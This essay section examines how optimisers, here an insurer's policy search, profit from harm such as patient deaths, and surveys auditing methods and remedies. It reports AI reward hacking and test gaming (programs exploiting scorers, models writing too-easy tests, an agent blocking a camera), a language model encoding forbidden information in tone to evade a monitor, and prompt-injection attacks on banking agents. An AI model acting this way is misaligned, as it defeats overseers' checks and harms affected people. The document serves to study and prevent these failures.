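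Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), includes a check during the search. After Vesper scores a new program, an independent agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail can't become parents of new ones. The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best answers total about 2.636, but without the check some programs scored above ten billion.

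The inspector rejected 7.8% of the programs in one setting and 16.6% in another when the stronger of two OpenAI models wrote them, and none when the weaker model did. Each figure averages only two runs, and the weaker model did all the inspecting, so it may have missed some tricks. The pattern still fits the earlier NetHack case, in which a better search found a loophole that older methods had not.

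Inspection reduced the number of programs the stronger model produced on the same budget from 452 to 338, when neither group could consult records of earlier attempts. The best valid score was 2.63599 with and without inspection, because the researchers could discard any score above 3 as impossible. An insurer has no such ceiling for savings, which makes inspection more useful. But Vesper's inspector would approve the policy that denies the drug, because the savings are real. The inspector would need a different instruction, such as to reject any policy that shortens lives in the simulator.

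### Comparing the whole outcome

An auditor can compare everything a simulator records, not only the score. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, did this for AI agents that handle simulated bank accounts and learn from experience. In the security tests, an attacker hid instructions in data the agent might read, such as a transaction description. The usual measure is how often the attacker succeeds. Li and Zhu also took the starting state of each account, replayed only what the customer had authorised, and compared the result with the account as the agent had left it. They counted any other transfer, changed amount or new password as an unauthorised change.

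| Measure | Before learning | After learning with SkillOpt | After learning with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks done correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Attacker's goal achieved | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Any unauthorised change | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

SkillOpt, which writes lessons from past tasks into a skills document, made the agent more useful and raised the attacker's success by 3.4 points, but unauthorised changes rose by 10.2 points. When Li and Zhu repeated the whole learning process three times, unauthorised changes rose every time and the attacker's success rose twice. With ReasoningBank, a different learning method, the attacker succeeded less often, but unauthorised changes still rose slightly.

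The insurer's version would compare each simulated member's outcomes under the two policies, including whether they are alive, in hospital or in debt. In the worked example, this would reveal the extra deaths that the manager's report omits. The comparison would show this difference even if nobody suspected the drug beforehand, but people would still have to decide which differences matter.

Before running any agent, Li and Zhu also tested the 16 official checks for ordinary tasks by giving each one a correct result and several wrong ones. Four checks accepted a wrong result. One accepted a payment of the right amount to the wrong person, and another accepted everything. An auditor can test a simulator the same way, by giving it a policy that doctors know to be deadly, such as refusing insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. If simulated deaths don't rise, the auditor can't rely on the simulator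 to show that any other policy doesn't cause deaths.

### When the second search fools its own evaluator

A search for harmful policies is also an optimiser, and it can exploit mistakes in the method that scores its results. This happened in Rainbow Teaming, which used evolution to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Its fitness function was a second model's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe.

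Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the search, told Dharna and colleagues that it found some prompts that worked and others so unlike normal text that the evaluator began to label safe answers as unsafe. The second group got high scores, so the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to exploit.

An insurer's auditor who used a surrogate model to predict deaths could have the same problem. The search would favour policies unlike any in the records, for which the surrogate predicts far too many deaths. Doctors would waste time on these false alarms, and the auditor might stop trusting the search. Scoring the worst policies again with a second model, fitted to different data, would remove many of the false alarms. It would not recover harmful policies that the first model had wrongly rated safe, because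 the search would have dropped them.

### A simulator without deaths

If a policy can't change the simulated death rate, a simulator can't reveal that the policy scores well because people die. This is the most serious limit on all these methods. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolved circuit that scored well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which could not have happened in a simulation that didn't include radio waves.

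A simulator that includes deaths can still give wrong results if it gets the drug's effect on them wrong. The table uses the insurer's costs and a death rate of 4% a year with the drug. It varies the death rate the simulator assumes without the drug, which in the example is actually 10% a year.

| Assumed yearly death rate without the drug | Effect of denial on five-year payouts per member | Extra deaths per 10,000 members |
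|---|---|---|
| 4% | costs $4,616 more | 0 |
| 5% | costs $2,424 more | 416 |
| 8% | saves $3,885 | 1,563 |
| 10% | saves $7,878 | 2,249 |

At 4%, denial looks like an expensive mistake that doesn't reduce anyone's chance of survival. At 5%, the simulator shows some extra deaths, but an auditor might conclude that no search for savings would choose the policy. Estimates of this rate can easily be too low. If they come from records in which only the mildest cases went without the drug, they have the same confounding as the asthma rule. The auditor should therefore run the simulator over the whole range of rates that doctors consider possible.

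A disagreement between the simulator and the insurer's own forecast can also reveal a missing cause. Suppose a simulator with a fixed death rate of 4% predicts a five-year cost for a member without the drug that is $12,494 higher than the insurer's accurate surrogate model predicts. The difference is the saving from earlier deaths, which the fixed death rate leaves out. The auditor should identify this cause before anyone adjusts the simulator to make the totals match.

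## Measuring deaths and other harm once the policy is in use

Counting deaths under the real policy can correct a simulator that has the wrong death rate. But the policy puts members at risk while the count goes on. The count also works only if someone plans it before launch, because afterwards the insurer may have nobody left under the old policy to compare with, and whoever chooses which outcomes to measure can choose reassuring ones.

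### Choosing what to count

The auditor already has a list of possible harms from checking the objective. Death from any cause should come first, because it is hard to misrecord and nobody has to judge whether the policy caused it. Hospital admissions, days without a prescribed drug and unpaid medical bills are worth counting too.

Because deaths can lower the number of admissions, the auditor should count everyone who went into hospital or died. The auditor should also start counting on the same day for both groups, because the readmissions dispute depended partly on when researchers began counting deaths.

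If the auditor tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a harmless policy has about a 64% chance of failing at least one test. It is better to name one or two main outcomes in writing before launch and to treat the rest as leads to investigate.

Measuring the deaths a policy causes requires comparing groups of members, because the files of those who died don't show who would have died anyway. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) summarises research on Americans covered by Medicare, which found that fewer than 10% of those who died within a year had a predicted risk of death above 50% when the year began. If 28 patients die after the insurer refuses to keep covering their drug, and 11 would have died anyway, a doctor with all 28 files still couldn't say which 17 deaths the refusal caused.

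### Keeping some members under the old policy

The insurer should randomly choose which members move to the new policy, keep the others under the old one, and compare deaths in the two groups. Comparing this year's deaths with last year's isn't enough, because the members are a year older and much else may have changed.

The US tax authority, the IRS, did something similar with letters. NIHCM, a non-profit health-care research organisation, describes how the IRS wrote to people who had paid a penalty for having no health insurance and told them how to get it. A random 86% of the sample got the letter. The researchers got their data on deaths from the Social Security Death File, so they didn't depend on insurers to report them. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin (2021) say in *Response to “Mortality and Science”* that the letters increased coverage and reduced deaths in middle age.

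In the insurer's case, the auditor should use diagnoses or past prescriptions to decide which patients count as affected before the draw. Comparing patients whose claims were refused under the new policy with everyone else would bring the confounding back. The analysis must also keep each patient in their original group, even if they appeal and get the drug. Moving patients who win an appeal to the other group would leave the new policy's group with the patients least able to fight a refusal.

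Randomising by doctor instead of by patient is often easier, but it makes the comparison less precise because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. The trial then needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 50 patients per doctor and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 1.49, so a trial that needed 280 patients per group would need about 417.

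### Following members who leave

An insurer's own files can miss deaths even when members are assigned to groups at random. Suppose 1,000 members lose coverage for the drug and 100 of them die within a year, but 60 of the 100 had already moved to a competitor that pays for it. The insurer's files show 40 deaths, the same number as among 1,000 members who kept their coverage.

The auditor should therefore match everyone in the original groups to a death register, whether or not they are still members. Matching is never perfect, and if it misses one death in ten in both groups, the measured difference in deaths will be a tenth too small. It would be worse if matching missed a larger share of deaths in one group than in the other, for example because the insurer stopped updating the addresses of people who left.

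### How many members the comparison needs

Tradeoffs' *The Deadly Costs of Charging Patients More for Prescriptions* (2021) points out that even large effects on mortality can go unnoticed because death is rare. The standard formula shows how rare events drive up the size of a trial. To compare yearly death rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

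members. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. If the policy makes no difference, the test should wrongly report one only 5% of the time, counting errors in both directions. If the difference is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power.

| Death rate under old policy | Death rate under new policy | Members per group | Extra deaths during the test year |
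|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 280 | 17 |
| 0.4% | 1% | 3,030 | 18 |
| 4% | 5% | 6,740 | 67 |
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 80,700 | 161 |

The first row is the insurer's drug, where a few hundred patients are enough to detect the harm. In the last row, the death rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. Among a million members, that means 2,000 extra deaths a year, but only a very large insurer could detect the rise within a year.

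An auditor who counts deaths among all members, rather than only the drug's users, can lose the advantage of the first row. Suppose 1% of members take the drug and 2% of all members die each year. Refusing users the drug raises the overall death rate only to 2.06%, and detecting that increase would take about 867,000 members per group. Detecting the increase among users alone takes 280 per group.

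### Small pilots and late deaths

An insurer might pilot a policy on 1,000 members and compare them with 1,000 others. If the true death rates are 2.2% with the policy and 2.0% without it, the insurer has about a 6% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. About one in five of those significant results would wrongly suggest that the policy saves lives. The observed difference would also have to be more than six times as large as the true one to be significant.

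Such a pilot will usually find no significant increase in deaths. If 20 people died in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +1.2 percentage points. For a million members, the top of that range is 12,000 extra deaths a year. The auditor should ask for this interval whenever an insurer says a pilot found no harm.

If the harm continues, following people for longer reduces the number the trial needs. Over five years, the annual rates of 2.0% and 2.2% become 9.6% and 10.5%, and the trial needs about 16,800 members per group instead of 80,700. A trial of the insurer's drug would need only about 61 per group. But everyone in the new policy's group runs the extra risk for all five years.

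A short pilot can also end before the harm begins. In the worked example, the deaths come at the end of each year, so a nine-month pilot would record none. If the insurer then moved everyone to the new policy, it would lose the comparison group just as the deaths started. Keeping the two groups separate after the pilot, or at least matching both to the death register for several years, is much cheaper than starting again.

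### Repeated looks and a stopping rule

Researchers should check for deaths throughout a trial, but every check is another chance for a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check. With ten checks, a simple version uses a 0.5% level each time.

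That remedy mainly guards against false alarms. Here, the rule for stopping should be fairly easy to trigger, because missing a real alarm leads to more deaths, while a false one means the insurer pays for a drug a little longer than necessary.

One such rule raises an alarm if 15 or more of the first 20 deaths in two groups of equal size fall in the new policy's group. If the policy makes no difference, each death is about equally likely to fall in either group, and the rule gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the true death rates are 10% under the new policy and 4% in the other group, the rule detects the harm 47% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises the false alarm rate to about 6% and the detection rate to 66%, which looks like the better choice here. With 280 patients in each group and deaths spread over the year, the 20th death would come about halfway through.

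The rule should be written down before launch, along with the name of the person who can invoke it. That person shouldn't work for the department that gets credit for the savings.

### Plans that closed

Most policies are never tested in a trial. Without one, the auditor can look for a natural experiment, an event that moves people from one policy to another for reasons unrelated to their health.

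Abaluck, Caceres Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality Effects and Choice Across Private Health Insurance Plans*, used insurance plan closures this way. They studied Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people on Medicare. They first compared one-year death rates among plans in the same county, after adjusting for members' age, sex, race and low-income status and for chance variation in small plans. The adjusted rates varied widely, with a standard deviation across plans of 1.1 percentage points in a population where 4.7% died each year.

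Some plans might have high death rates because they attract sicker people. Abaluck and colleagues separated this from the plan's own effect by following people whose plans closed. Most members stay in the same plan each year, but a closure forces everyone to choose again, and they tend to end up in more typical plans. If a high-mortality plan was itself raising its members' risk, their death rate should fall once they left, whereas any illness they already had would go with them.

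Death rates fell among people who had to leave high-mortality plans. When a plan closed, each extra point in its death rate meant that its members moved to plans with rates 0.72 points lower, compared with members of similar plans that stayed open. Their own death rate fell by 0.76 points on the same comparison. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.06, with a standard error of 0.10, so a plan that looked one point deadlier was in fact about one point deadlier on average. People who had to leave low-mortality plans became more likely to die. The disruption of losing a plan can't explain both changes, because it would have pushed both groups' death rates in the same direction.

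The method still relies on two assumptions about the people who moved. The first is that their unobserved health is related to their old plan's death rate in the same way as for people whose plans stayed open. The second, which Abaluck and colleagues call the fallback condition, is that their new plans are not unusually good or bad in ways that the plans' death rates fail to capture. For instance, the estimate would be too high if people leaving bad plans had chosen their next one unusually carefully. The checks on members' characteristics and the features of their new plans found only small imbalances.

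The result is an average, so it can't show that a particular plan caused deaths, and it doesn't identify which rules did. Mortality tended to be lower in plans that paid out a larger share of their premiums in claims, by 0.14 points for every ten points of that share. But the financial features in the study explained at most 3% of the variation between plans. Networks of doctors and hospitals may explain more. The study doesn't show that any insurer profited from deaths or chose its rules by automated search.

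These differences had little influence on which plans members chose. The government's star ratings, which are meant to help them choose, had no detectable relationship with a plan's effect on mortality. From market shares and premiums, Abaluck and colleagues calculated that people would pay at most about $200 to $295 for a one-percentage-point cut in their yearly risk of death. The researchers' lowest estimate of what such a cut is worth to these people was $6,500. If the hypothetical insurer's members behaved the same way, very few would leave over a policy that killed some of them.

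In an earlier study, Duggan, Gruber and Vabson found that when a county's only Medicare Advantage plan closed, hospital use rose but deaths did not change. The two findings are compatible if the effects of closing better and worse plans cancel out on average. In another study, low-income patients were assigned to plans at random, which removes the problem of sicker people choosing certain plans, but the study was too small to detect differences in mortality. In a 2020 draft, Abaluck and colleagues estimated that moving people out of the worst 5% of plans could save tens of thousands of lives a year. They left this estimate out of the published abstract, and they warn in the article that good plans might not have room for everyone.

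The closures in the study affected about 323,000 people over four years. *Disruptions in Medicare Advantage Coverage in 2026* (James, 2026) reports that 2.9 million people, about 10% of members, lost their plan for 2026, compared with about 1% a year between 2018 and 2024. This would allow a much larger repeat of the study, but not in places like Vermont, where 92% of members lost their plan and there is almost nobody to compare them with.

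### Birthdays and the price of drugs

*The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2021) uses people's birth months as a natural experiment. Under Medicare's drug insurance at the time, members typically paid about 25% of the cost of their drugs until total spending for the year reached about $2,500. After that they paid the full price until spending became very high or a new year began. People usually join in the month they turn 65, and the $2,500 threshold was the same however late in the year they joined. Someone who joined in February 2008 could therefore average $228 a month in total drug spending through December before paying full price, compared with $628 for someone who joined in September.

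The month in which people join the plan depends on their birthday, so it is almost random. Chandra and colleagues focused on 96,849 people whose early spending was high enough for the limit to matter. By the end of the year, 35% of those who joined in February had passed the limit, compared with 0.6% of those who joined in September. For every $100 less in a person's monthly budget, the chance of dying in December rose by 0.0164 percentage points, or 13.9%.

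The pattern closely fits the rules of the scheme. The month of joining made no difference to people who spent little on drugs. Among the 3% who spent the most, the effect was reversed, because early joiners got past the gap and reached the level where drugs were nearly free again. The effect was significant only in December, and it disappeared soon after prices reset in January. Chandra and colleagues also ran the same analysis 541 times on groups whose drug budgets did not depend on their birthdays, and the real effect was larger than 527 of the results.

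The main estimate of 13.9% is still fragile because it rests on only about 114 deaths, or 0.118% of 96,849 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 1% increase to a 27% increase. The effect was significant in the years before the government began closing the gap in 2011 and not afterwards, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it shrank. The first draft, also by Chandra and colleagues, reported a 32.7% increase in monthly deaths for a 33.6% increase in price. It measured a different change, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 13.9%, but it illustrates how much the main estimate can depend on the method. The journal version (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) kept the 13.9%.

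Even a few weeks without some drugs may kill people. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1975 trial that alternated a heart drug with a placebo in 20 patients. Ten had serious heart problems, all during the placebo weeks, and six of these were heart attacks or deaths. Stopping some drugs suddenly is more dangerous than never having taken them. The patients at highest risk of a heart attack or stroke cut back most on heart drugs when their budgets shrank. In a small survey, only a third of patients thought missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

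Under the rule that makes patients renew their approval every 30 days, a missed renewal could cause deaths within weeks, and the auditor would see the gap in prescriptions first. In the Medicare data, the difference in drug supply was already significant in September, three months before the difference in deaths was.

*Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries*, published in 2025, found a similar effect by comparing 1.9 million poorer patients who lost Medicaid at different times of year. Those who lost it between January and June kept a drug subsidy for fewer months than those who lost it later. After 17 months, 78.3 per 1,000 of the first group had died, compared with 75.3 of the second, a difference of 3.0 (confidence interval 2.1 to 3.9). The gap was 5.6 per 1,000 among patients with the highest drug spending. Penn Today puts the total at nearly 3,000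 extra deaths. This isn't an exact replication, since these patients were poorer and lost a subsidy for longer than those in the earlier study. People who lose Medicaid in spring may also differ from those who lose it in autumn. But the estimate is far more precise because it is based on many more deaths.

The study of plan closures provides weaker support than it first appears to. Plans that covered some drug costs in the gap had yearly death rates 0.46 points lower, which Chandra and colleagues regard as similar to their own result. But the difference fell to 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.22, when Abaluck and colleagues also accounted for premiums and the share paid out in claims.

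### Whether such studies can be trusted

In *Mortality and Science*, Kaestner (2021) criticised two other studies of insurance and deaths, the letter experiment and Miller, Johnson and Wherry's analysis of Medicaid's expansion. Kaestner argued that both had far too little statistical power, so their estimates of the effect were probably too large and might even be in the wrong direction. Kaestner also objected that we can learn almost nothing about other populations from one of the studies, and that hidden differences between groups probably biased the other.

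Goldin and colleagues replied that Kaestner had found no error in their analysis and offered no new evidence. In their *Response to “Mortality and Science”*, Miller and Wherry reported mistakes in Kaestner's power calculations and said that their study could detect effects of a reasonable size. By contrast, a study of the expansion of insurance under the Affordable Care Act found that death rates in the groups it compared had already been diverging before the expansion, and that even a few more years of data would not give it reasonable power, according to an abstract reproduced by the physician McCanne.

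Kaestner's general point is sound, and it also undermines a pilot with 1,000 members. A small study that reports no effect on deaths deserves as much suspicion as one that reports a large effect. Chandra and colleagues note that a doctor would need about 30,000 patients, with interruptions assigned at random, to notice a 35% rise in a death rate of 1%. The formula above gives nearly the same number, whereas a typical American doctor has about 2,000 patients.

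### When the auditor already suspects harm

In the insurer's case, members of the comparison group are safer because they still get the drug, so the ethical concern is for the people under the new policy. If good trials have already shown that the drug cuts deaths from 10% to 4%, running the comparison would cause about 17 deaths to confirm what doctors already know. A trial is easier to defend for a rule whose effects are really in doubt, such as a new form or a shorter renewal period. Even then, members should know about the trial.

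A comparison can also harm the people who don't get the new policy. If the IRS letters saved lives, some people died because they weren't sent one. An insurer that found its new policy was saving lives would have the same reason to end the comparison early as one that found it was killing people.

Refusing to run a trial doesn't protect anyone if the insurer then applies the policy to everybody. An insurer with a million members could use either of two designs to look for a rise in the death rate from 2.0% to 2.2%, with the same 80% chance of detecting it within a year. If it kept about 40,200 members under the old policy and moved everyone else to the new one, about 1,920 people would die because of the new policy in that time. If it moved only 80,700 members and compared them with another 80,700 under the old policy, the number would be 161. Insurers will probably prefer the first design,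 because it delivers most of the savings at once.

Once the stopping rule is met, the insurer should put everyone back on the old policy and keep counting, since some of the harm may come later. It also has to contact the members who left, who may not know that they went without a drug they needed.

Natural experiments don't require researchers to assign people to a risk. Chandra and colleagues used one partly because deliberately interrupting patients' drugs may be unethical. But natural experiments usually reveal harm years after it happened. In this case, the plan closures ended in 2011 and the study appeared in 2021.

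### Who holds the data

An outside auditor needs to know which policy applied to each member and when, what the insurer refused, and who died. The insurer has the records of policies and refusals, and a public register records the deaths. Medicare's records show which plan each member belongs to and whether they are alive, which is why both natural experiments used them. But Abaluck and colleagues had hospital claims only for people in the government's own plan, and their records of which hospitals private plans used were consistent in only three states. Chandra and colleagues had diagnoses for only about half of their patients.

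None of these files would show that an algorithm had refused a particular drug. Autor remarks that companies usually keep such algorithms to themselves, so researchers have to study them without access. They can often document a disparity without being able to explain it. An auditor with Medicare's data but not the insurer's might find that one plan's members die more often but never learn which rule was responsible.

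A third party that both the insurer and the register trust could match the names and report only the number of deaths in each group. The insurer and the register then wouldn't have to give their files to the auditor or to each other. Whether anyone can compel an insurer to take part depends on the law.

Publishing each plan's death rate would at least let outsiders see which plans to investigate. The US government did not do this when Abaluck and colleagues wrote. They warn, however, that plans might respond to publication by recruiting healthier members instead of keeping their members healthier.

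## Changing the objective or the search so that harm does not pay

An insurer that learns why its policy saves money can withdraw it, but the next search will probably select a similar policy unless the insurer also changes the objective or the search method. Several remedies would have kept the drug in the worked example, though some would have worked only because of the example's particular numbers.

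### A price on deaths

An objective can include a penalty for each extra death a policy causes. In the worked example, denial no longer improves the objective once the penalty reaches about $35,000 per death.

That price is right only for a five-year horizon. The break-even price is about $8,000 over three years, $115,000 over ten and $700,000 over thirty. It rises because the savings keep growing, while the number of extra deaths levels off and then falls, since everyone eventually dies under either policy. Crediting the score for each year a member lives avoids this problem. After a credit of $23,000 a year, a treated member costs nothing and an untreated one costs $1,000 a year, so covering the drug is cheaper at every horizon.

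The finance department shouldn't choose the figure, because a low price makes its savings look better. The study of plan closures offers one independent figure. Its lowest estimate of what people gain from a one-percentage-point cut in their yearly risk of death was $6,500, or $650,000 per death prevented. That price would easily rule out denial over five or ten years but would narrowly fail to do so over thirty. Any price also permits some deaths, because a policy that saves more than the price per death still scores better. Some people will object to that on principle, but without a price, an insurer with a limited budget needs another way to choose between expensive treatments.

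Putting a price on deaths does not stop the search from selecting policies that cause other harms. Suppose a cheaper drug keeps patients alive just as well but leaves many of them in constant pain, and each member who takes it costs the insurer $22,500 a year in total. The five-year cost is $103,853, so the original search would have selected denial, at $98,282. With a price of $50,000 per extra death, denial costs $109,526 and the painful drug becomes the cheapest option. The insurer could add pain to the objective too, but Lehman considers it often unrealistic, and at best tedious, to anticipate every harm.

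In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) produced a shift of this kind in a real training run. They trained a small language model to score highly with a reward model and penalised long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change when they trained the model without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

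They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that moved the fault elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Testers have to look at what the model produces after retraining, and measure more than the fault they penalised. None of the 30 published fixes that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. An insurer that adds a price on deaths should therefore run the search again and check the new winning policy against the whole list of harms, rather than only confirm that the old policy now scores badly.

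### A limit on deaths

A hard limit rejects any policy under which too many people die, however much money the policy saves. If the limit is a yearly death rate of 5% among people with the illness, the search can't select a policy that denies them the drug, because 10% of them die each year without it.

However, the objective does not penalise deaths below the limit. A policy that raised the annual death rate from 4% to 5% would pass, and would cause 416 extra deaths per 10,000 members over five years. The limit also has to apply separately to the patients a rule affects, because their deaths may barely change the rate for the whole membership.

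*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a constraint of this kind first, so that a system pursues its own objective only among actions that are acceptable for the people they affect. It contrasts this with earlier work that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack", an allowed loss of performance. That order would be risky for the insurer's patients. With a slack of 5%, the search could spend up to about $103,200 per member to avoid harm, but covering the drug costs $106,161, so the patients would keep it only if the slack were at least about 8%.

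Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing an objective to choosing constraints and weights. That is true, but doctors may well find it easier to agree on a maximum death rate than on a price for each death.

Penalising deaths in the objective and setting a limit on them both depend on a good estimate of deaths. If the insurer forecasts payouts accurately but uses a simulator whose death rate stays the same when claims are denied, the search will still choose denial, whatever the penalty or limit.

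### Leaving out what a policy gains through deaths

A path-specific objective doesn't count deaths against a policy. It removes whatever the policy gains or loses through them. To compute it, Farquhar and colleagues choose a default action ā and work out what the sensitive variable Z, here survival, would have been under that default. They then score every candidate action a as if Z still had those values:

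score of a = U(a, Z_ā).

The insurer's default is to cover the drug. With survival held at 96% a year, the objective no longer counts the $12,494 that denial saves through earlier deaths. Denial then costs $110,776 over five years, $4,616 more than covering the drug, so the search rejects it.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default values. The most principled is to simulate a policy that people trust. Where that isn't possible, designers can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze it at its starting value. In the insurer's case, denial costs more whichever default is used, but the amount varies. It would cost $5,000 more if the default were that nobody ever died, and $4,095 more if the default were to deny the drug, so that survival stayed at 90% a year for both policies.

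In an invented example, a system is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person in and collects 10 points. A path-specific optimiser computes its score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way, and its objective gives it no incentive to help them out.

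The same gap could lead to deaths among the insurer's patients. Suppose an untreated member cost $22,000 a year instead of $24,000, so that the drug cost more than the care it prevented. Denial would then save $4,616 over five years with survival held fixed. The path-specific search would still deny the drug, and the same 2,249 extra people per 10,000 would die, because the search removes the incentive to cause deaths but does not penalise them.

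Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives safety only where the sensitive variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. A patient's survival isn't stable, since refusing a drug that the patient needs is just as dangerous when it is done only to save money. An insurer would need both a path-specific objective and a limit on deaths.

Estimating the score is also difficult. No trial can measure what members would cost if they were denied the drug but survived as if they had taken it, because that combination never occurs. A simulator can calculate it if its causal paths are right. People must also make the ethical choice of which variables to treat this way.

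### Moving policies between groups of members

Context swapping, a method from Krueger and colleagues, trains several learners in separate copies of the same environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner changes its environment for later gain, a competing learner receives that gain because the first has already moved to another copy. The method doesn't need a causal diagram.

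Suppose the insurer tests five policies on five groups of members and rotates the policies among the groups every year. Four cover the drug and one denies it. The policy that denies it applies to each group for only one year, after policies that kept the death rate at 4%. Its five-year cost is therefore $110,776 per original member, the same as under the path-specific objective. The savings from the deaths it causes are credited to the policies that follow it in each group. A rotation like this should be run only in a simulator, because with real members it would interrupt treatment and some would die.

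In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping works best when there are more groups than steps between rounds of copying. With fewer groups, a learner returns to an environment it has already changed before the next comparison.

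Swapping did not work in the simulated news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues repeated that test with 100 random starts and suggest an explanation. Swapping slowed learning at first, so readers' interests changed less. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and accurate recommendations show readers the same topics repeatedly, which changed their interests more than using no remedy. Three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the change, though even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat. These versions did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

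### Shorter horizons and approval of each step

A short horizon would protect coverage of the drug, but the insurer would also lose some good prevention programmes. For example, a programme that costs $500 in its first year and saves $300 in each later year doesn't pay for itself until year three, which is also when denying the drug starts to save money.

*MONA*, a Google DeepMind method, trains a system on one step at a time. An overseer's approval is meant to keep the benefit of foresight. The overseer adds points for steps that look useful for the future, so the system has no reason to learn a long plan that the overseer would not understand. The overseer must award these points without seeing the outcome.

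In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning it but described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. With *MONA*, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference.

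In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. The model trained with *MONA* had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, judged by tests it had never seen. The third experiment was a grid game in which a program is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when a box goes in, but the program can block the camera with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released results that the program cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after training with *MONA*.

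Those figures assume a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with overseers that had learned from examples, the best version still never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. The programs in this test trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may not have learned enough.

It matters where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and awarded points based on its decision, and the coded language came back. The insurer could make the same mistake by scoring each decision with its forecast of five-year payouts, because denying the drug would score well. A doctor who judged each refusal without seeing the savings would not approve of denying it.

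*MONA* also does not address a harmful step that brings an immediate reward. If care for an untreated patient cost $22,000 a year, denying treatment would save $1,000 immediately, and patients would be protected only if the overseer's disapproval outweighed that saving.

### Stopping short of the optimum

Since thorough optimisation causes much of the trouble, researchers have also proposed optimising less. Lehman mentions "satisficing", which means accepting any result that is good enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that when an objective captures only part of what people want, limiting an optimiser's capabilities enough can give better results than either full optimisation or ignoring the objective.

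This doesn't help the insurer, because denying the drug isn't an extreme policy. In the worked example, a policy picked at random from those that save money has an 80% chance of refusing the drug. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that optimising less strongly does not repair an unreliable objective.

### Staying close to the current policy

A more selective form of restraint penalises a policy for leading to situations that are rare under the current one. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people choose an objective because it tracks what they want under familiar behaviour. Under an insurer's current policy, for instance, low payouts mostly mean healthy members. The connection breaks when the search finds unfamiliar ways to score well. Their method maximises

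J − λ√χ²,

where J is the score and χ² measures how differently the new and current policies distribute their time across situations and actions. The theory sets λ at σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the objective under the current policy and r is its correlation with the true goal. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty.

One of their tests is probably the closest published experiment to the insurer's case. In it, a policy decides how much insulin to give simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The true goal was the patients' health, but the objective gave priority to lower spending on insulin. The table shows scores on the true goal in this simulator and two others. Higher scores are better, and those for glucose and traffic are in thousands.

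| Simulator | Current policy | Objective alone | Best penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

Optimising the objective alone was disastrous for the simulated patients, but adding the penalty produced a better policy than the current one. When the penalty compared only the doses, however, the best result was −73.4, slightly worse than the current policy, because slightly smaller doses of insulin can push glucose far outside the healthy range. An insurer should likewise compare patient outcomes under the two policies rather than their rules, since refusing one drug may change only one rule out of hundreds.

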